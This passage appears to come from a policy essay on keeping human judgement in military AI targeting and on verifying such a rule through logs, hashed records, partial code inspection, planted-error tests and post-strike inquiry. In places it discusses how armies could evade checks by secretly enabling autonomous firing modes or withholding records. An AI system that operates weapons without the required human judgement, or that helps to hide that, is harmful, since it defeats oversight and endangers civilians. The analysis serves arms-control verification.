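The most useful idea to borrow is the American requirement of positive human action. Applied to conventional weapons, it would prohibit strikes that proceed unless a supervisor objects in time, without requiring any test of what the supervisor was thinking. It would still allow an officer to approve forty recommendations an hour, because each approval is a positive action.

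Petrov's case supports a second requirement, that the officer have an independent source of information. Petrov could compare the satellite data with the radar data. An officer who sees only a targeting system's output has nothing to compare it with and is unlikely to catch an error that isn't obvious.

Reserving certain decisions for senior people also works outside the nuclear field. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders reportedly needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. Governments could agree that a person must judge the legality of any attack above such a threshold, or of any attack on a dam or a nuclear power station. These attacks are rare and usually planned, so they are closer to a nuclear launch than to a drone's attack on a lorry. The weakness of a casualty threshold is that someone has to estimate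 the deaths first. If a machine makes the estimate, an error could keep the strike from reaching the person who was supposed to judge it.

For most non-nuclear attacks, number and speed cause different difficulties, though people often mention them together. If a headquarters considers 100 strikes a day and each needs ten minutes of an officer's attention, the work takes just under 17 hours, which three officers could share. A thousand strikes would need about 21 officers working eight hours each, which is expensive but within a large army's means. The number of strikes alone is therefore a weak excuse for leaving out human judgement.

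Speed is a better reason to automate a ship's defences. If 20 missiles will hit a ship within 40 seconds, the crew has two seconds for each, and more officers would not help much. The crew has to judge beforehand when the defences may fire and at what targets. Nuclear planners also rely on advance judgement, in the options that lawyers review and the letters that British commanders carry, but a person must still act before a nuclear weapon is launched. A ship's defences in automatic mode can fire without that further step. The most important question is therefore how long the crew's judgement remains good, and the nuclear pledges offer little guidance on it.

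## Whether compliance can be verified

An army that keeps an officer in charge of each attack accepts some delay, and it will want to know whether its enemy does too. This matters less for the nuclear pledges, because each nuclear state has its own reasons to keep a person in charge of a launch. For non-nuclear strikes, governments would want verification, meaning procedures for checking that other states keep an agreement. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) takes its standard from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who considered verification good enough if it would expose any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit.

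### The same drone with and without an operator

An inspector cannot tell by looking at an armed drone whether an operator or the drone's computer decides when to fire. The same camera, radio, computer and missiles can be used with software that fires only when an operator presses a button, or with software that decides when to fire. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, warned that the change could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

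An army is unlikely to let inspectors read a drone's software, because an enemy who knew how the drone recognised targets could learn to fool it. Even if the army did, it could load a different version as soon as they left. Altmann (2024) concludes in *Verification Is Possible* that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and machine guns. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

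Those difficulties would arise even under a rule that required only the press of a button. A non-delegation rule is harder to verify because it requires a legal judgement, which takes place in someone's head. An officer presses the same button whether or not they have weighed nine deaths against one gun. The American wording of March 2026, which Varella reported, raises the same problem because it refers to "good faith human judgement and care", and good faith is a state of mind.

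Human Rights Watch wants a treaty's central duty to apply to conduct, "the use of force", rather than to particular systems, so that new technology would not make the treaty obsolete. This is sensible drafting, but it makes inspection harder, because inspectors can examine a weapon before it is used but can't examine an attack that hasn't happened yet.

### Five things to check

Investigators can check whether a human could have made a legal judgement by establishing whether someone was present, had the relevant information, had time to consider it and had the authority to refuse. They then have to ask whether that person actually made a judgement, which no instrument can detect.

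| What has to be true | Evidence it can leave | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A human was present | Logins, a physical key, video of the console | Someone else used the key |
| The human had the information | A copy of what the screen displayed | The officer did not look, or the data were wrong |
| The human had time | Time stamps, duty rosters, the number of recommendations | The officer spent the time on something else |
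| The human could refuse | Orders, past refusals, the later careers of those who refused | Informal pressure |
| The human actually judged | Nothing direct; only reasons, questions and performance in tests | Reasons that someone copied or a machine wrote |

Equipment can record whether a person was present, what information they had and how much time they had to decide, so these conditions leave the best evidence. Documents can only partly show whether that person had the authority to refuse. A written rule that any officer may reject a recommendation means little if officers who do so are soon removed from their posts, and investigators would have to interview people to find that out.

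The Deutscher Bundestag paper's criteria for effective human control include an understanding of the system, monitoring and the attribution of responsibility. An army could meet all the criteria without an officer ever making the judgement that the criteria are meant to support.

Time is the most useful of the five for an inspector, because arithmetic alone can sometimes rule out compliance. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations in a day and two reviewers each work eight hours. If they split the recommendations and take no breaks, they have just under 58 seconds for each one, or half that if both must consider every recommendation. An inspector can work this out from the roster and a count of recommendations, without learning how the army finds its targets.

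But the average can mislead. If 900 of the recommendations were so poor that a reviewer rejected each in five seconds, those rejections took 75 minutes and left almost nine minutes for each of the other 100. An inspector should therefore ask how many recommendations the reviewers approved and how long each approval took. If they approved 900 in a day, they could have weighed civilian harm carefully in only a fraction of the cases, however they divided their time.

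### Treaties that count objects

The best-known inspection systems cover things that inspectors can count. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors from an international organisation visit them and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023 the organisation had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. A party may also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country.

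New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify because the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts told them apart by using a detector to measure the neutrons their warheads gave off.

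Inspectors can detect the neutrons a warhead emits, and a government that wants to cheat has to build or hide a physical object. Software has no comparable physical signature, and it can be changed after the inspectors leave. The same paper considers interpretability research, which tries to translate a neural network's workings into concepts people understand, and finds it too immature to provide evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect reading of the network would not be enough to verify compliance with a non-delegation rule, because it would show what the machine recommended but not what the officer did with the recommendation.

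Strict inspection is unusual. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the following decade, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues think verification systems require mutual trust at a moment of high vulnerability. They also suggest that adversaries built the most durable ones when undetected cheating would have been disastrous and they had no other way to discover it. The second explanation is more convincing, since governments that trusted each other would have had less need for inspectors.

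The CCW's protocols rely mostly on self-reporting by governments, a practice Wan and colleagues compare to pupils checking their own homework. The amended protocol on mines calls for annual reports on subjects such as training, mine clearance and national legislation, and for consultation among its parties about problems, but it doesn't provide for inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers doesn't require reports.

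The GGE on LAWS followed the same model in its draft of December 2025. Each state was to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that might involve violations of IHL. An army would investigate itself, and the paragraph did not require it to share the findings with anyone abroad. When the group debated the paragraph in September 2026, Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". Ukraine argued that investigation is a customary duty and does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out the duty.

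According to UN Transcripts, before the group's report was adopted, Türkiye declared that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The December draft had asked for none of these. Türkiye's concern is understandable given its large drone industry, but its statement makes it much less likely that a future CCW instrument will let foreign inspectors examine a weapon's software. Any workable verification mechanism will probably have to work without access to source code.

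### Tamper-evident records

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of checking weapons beforehand. Their scheme has four steps:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Each of them has a physical key, without which the weapon will not work.
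2. A program computes a hash of this record, a short code that changes if anyone later alters even a single bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A sealed device, whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box". It also sends the hash to a similar device on the weapon, which separately registers the moment of firing.
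4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections, while the army keeps the records. If a dispute arises, the army hands over the record and the organisation checks that it still produces the same hash.

The command must come before the shot, so the two time stamps would show if a weapon fired before it was commanded to. Altmann would let the organisation request records at random or when it has grounds for suspicion. Requests would come after some months, but probably not much more than a year, when the records no longer matter to the fighting. The hashes would be meaningless to a spy. Armies already record remote-controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be small compared with that of the weapons.

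Checking a small random sample of records can reveal violations even when they are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of a large collection of records show violations, such as a missing operator or an approval within one second. The probability that 100 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so a sample of 100 has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one violation. With 200 records, the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

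Sampling is reliable only if the records are complete and true. If the army withholds every record of a violation, the inspectors will find nothing, however many records they examine. If the records are complete but the inspectors recognise only half of the violations, a sample of 100 exposes at least one violation about 63 per cent of the time. The inspectors also can't recognise a violation that leaves no trace, such as an officer who stared at the screen for five minutes without considering the people on it.

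The hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the device sealed it, but not that the record was true at that moment. The device on the weapon records firings separately, which makes it harder to leave out an attack, but it does not help with a weapon that the army never registered. Altmann accepts that researchers still have to study possible ways of cheating, and that the scheme needs development and testing. Weapons that destroy themselves in an attack would have to send their data to the control station beforehand, which jamming may prevent.

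The scheme was also designed for a treaty under which a human selects each target. It fits less well with a weapon that someone launches in the morning and that chooses a target in the afternoon. The record of the orchard strike would show the operator's approval in the morning, the pickers back in the footage by noon, and no further command before the weapon fired. Under a rule that required a fresh judgement when circumstances changed, this would be strong evidence of a violation. Under the text that the GGE adopted in September, the same record would probably show that the operator had complied, so a vague rule remains hard to enforce even with perfect records.

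Governments came fairly close to asking for records of some kind. The draft report of July 2026 still required that the operation of these weapons be traceable, and the ICRC wanted to keep this requirement, but the adopted report dropped it. The United Kingdom explained in the United Nations debate that traceability usually means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, rather than being able to trace a weapon to the person who answers for it. Utrecht University, an observer, suggested a more practical sentence asking states to keep records, "such as operational logs", to let them review how a weapon had functioned.

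### Reviews, demonstrations and partial inspections

States could also share the legal reviews they carry out before adopting a weapon. The December 2025 draft encouraged them to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and the United Kingdom thought this could build international confidence in the standards they apply. Sharing only methods would reveal little about a weapon's performance. It could show that a government had a review procedure and asked who would judge whether an attack was lawful, but not whether anyone followed the answer in practice.

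A full published review would be more valuable. Suppose a government approved a loitering munition only on condition that an operator watched the video and could call off the strike. If the army later used the munition with nobody watching, critics could quote that condition against the government. Governments may therefore be reluctant to publish such conditions, or may write them loosely.

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect a weapon without reading all its software. A drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, sensors and firing. The army could open only the firing subsystem to inspectors and keep the rest secret, including the operating system. The inspectors would trace where the firing subsystem's commands came from. If a command to fire could come from a part they were not allowed to see, they would assume that AI could give it. The weapon would pass if every command to fire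 came from a human through parts they could see.

To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code. They could also attach a sensor that measures the radiation the electronics emit while running the code, since a change in the pattern might mean someone had altered it. Mittelsteadt presents these as ideas that engineers still need to develop. At best, they would prove that the weapon needs a human command, without showing whether the person giving it had considered anything first. Türkiye's statement also suggests how some governments would respond to a request for even part of the code.

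A demonstration could test the reviewers as well as the weapon. Airports already test screeners this way, by inserting images of guns and knives into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. An army could invite foreign observers to watch its officers review 200 recommendations, 20 of which contained a planted error, such as a school marked as a barracks. The observers would know the officers were capable of careful review if they caught 18 of the errors, but if they caught only two, having a human present would be of little use.

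This is probably the closest a test can come to checking judgement itself, but officers who know foreigners are watching will try harder than they do in the twelfth hour of a shift. Planting false targets among real ones during a war would give a more accurate result. It would also be dangerous, because a weapon could act on an officer's mistaken approval unless someone prevented it. Armies might do this to detect automation bias in their own officers, but they would have little reason to tell an enemy how often those officers fail.

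### Inquiry after an attack

Investigators can learn something from a strike even if the army responsible refuses to help. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests three kinds of evidence. The first is a weapon reacting faster than any person could. The second is a swarm of several hundred drones adapting to events in a way that suggests they did not each have an operator. The third is wreckage, which investigators can collect in a war that uses up drones by the million. A drone with no means of receiving instructions probably attacked by itself, whereas one without a chip suited to AI probably did not.

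Kallenborn acknowledges that each of these has limits. A large group of drones may have followed routes that someone programmed in advance. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a chip shows only what a drone could do. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) mentions a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The chip alone doesn't establish whether a human chose the target.

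In the institute's other example, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, and the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. A manufacturer may welcome the publicity, but an army accused of breaking a treaty would have a strong reason to say that an operator had been in charge.

Proving that a weapon acted autonomously would also do little to show a violation unless the rule forbade autonomy. If a commander may make the legal judgement before launch, investigators need to know what the commander knew and considered then, which they can't learn from the wreckage. An inquiry into decision-support software has the same problem, because the missile looks the same whether a person or software selected the target.

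On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. According to a *Military Times* investigation cited by Wan and colleagues, the likely cause was old data in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system that still classified the site as a military compound, although the building had been a school for over a decade.

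For a non-delegation rule, the important facts about Minab would be what the officers' screens displayed, whether anything revealed the age of the data, and how much time anyone had to check it. If an officer had carefully read a file that called the site a barracks and weighed the expected harm on that basis, the judgement would have been human, though disastrously wrong. If the officer had instead approved the target because the system was usually right, the strike would have violated the rule. An investigator at the site would find the same ruins in both cases, and could distinguish them only with the army's own records and witnesses.

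### What AI agreements can borrow

Researchers have recently done much more work on verifying agreements about AI in general. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools that could give one party more confidence that another is complying, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale development and deployment. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is cautiously optimistic that agreements on AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become about as easy to verify as nuclear agreements have been. Governments would first need to develop secure ways to inspect the chips without exposing secrets and build at least an incomplete inspection system.

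This optimism depends on inspectors being able to locate and count the thousands of chips in a data centre, much as they can count missiles. But a drone can run a small model on a single chip, and an agreement on data centres would not reveal whether the drone waits for permission to fire. The research is more relevant to large decision-support systems, whose models may run in data centres. Monitoring those centres might eventually confirm which model an army used and how heavily, but it would not show whether officers read the recommendations they received.

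### Is an unverifiable rule worth having?

No combination of these mechanisms would prove that an officer made a legal judgement. Opponents of a treaty can argue that a rule nobody can check only restrains honest armies. Altmann writes that in arms control generally, even governments that meant to comply have a reason to keep a forbidden weapon if they suspect that others are secretly keeping it. Altmann also notes that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing agreements they disliked for other reasons.

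Supporters can reply that much of IHL has never depended on inspectors. Armies teach the rules in training, commanders enforce them, lawyers advise on targets, and courts occasionally try those who break them. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither has compliance measures. But these are easy cases, because neither weapon would help an army much, whereas delegating judgement to a machine could make an army considerably faster.

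Proportionality makes a better comparison. Obeying the rule can mean giving up a valuable attack, and compliance depends on what a commander expected, which no inspector can observe. Courts infer this from facts such as the weapon, the target and the information available, and they don't always agree. In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because it treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of deliberate attacks on towns. The following year, the appeal judges rejected that standard and acquitted him by three votes to two. Hardly anyone concludes from such cases that the law should drop proportionality.

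Training and discipline work well against a careless officer but badly if the government itself decides to delegate, because officers who insist on judging for themselves are then disobeying orders. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose national laws that require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. An army would need many people to develop, test and operate a secret autonomous mode, and any of them might reveal it. Gubrud and Altmann would also add routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases, and they expect national intelligence agencies to notice any programme large enough to threaten another country's security. These safeguards were more reassuring before the war in Ukraine, where manufacturers can test new software in combat on drones flying among thousands of others.

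Nitze's standard helps to separate violations that matter militarily from those that matter only legally. An army gains almost nothing by secretly delegating one judgement in fifty, so failing to detect this would not endanger its enemy, though it might endanger civilians. An army that removed its officers from every decision along a front could gain a real advantage. Its enemy would probably notice the faster reactions within days, long before an inspector received any records, and could change its own software in response. A state may need years to catch up with a rival that has cheated on missiles, but it might match this violation in an afternoon if it had an autonomous mode ready. Both sides would therefore want to write and test such a mode in peacetime, so the rule might last only until the first serious battle.

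The objection is therefore strongest where a rule must restrain two evenly matched armies at war, and much weaker for the many strikes in which no rival is waiting to exploit a delay. Compliance can also be partly verified, because three of the five elements leave good evidence. Drafters could make the rule easier to check by specifying those elements, for example by requiring a recent image of the area or a minimum review time. Armies might then treat meeting those specific requirements as the whole duty.

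### Courts

Compliance is easier to verify in courts than in armies. A judgment normally comes with reasons, the case file contains the evidence the judge had, and the losing side has the knowledge and motive to look for mistakes. National inquiries, such as the Australian royal commission that reported on Robodebt in 2023, can compel officials to testify and hand over documents, but no international inspector has comparable power over an army.

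Reasons don't prove that a judge exercised judgement, because a judge can sign an opinion that a machine wrote. Experiments by Posner and Saran also suggest that the reasons given by humans and machines don't reliably show what influenced a decision. An appeal court can still test whether the reasons support the result and decide the case again if they don't.

Public authorities that use AI agents may find it harder to identify who made a decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. A benefits office could therefore keep a complete log of 100,000 decisions and still be unable to name an official who made any of them.
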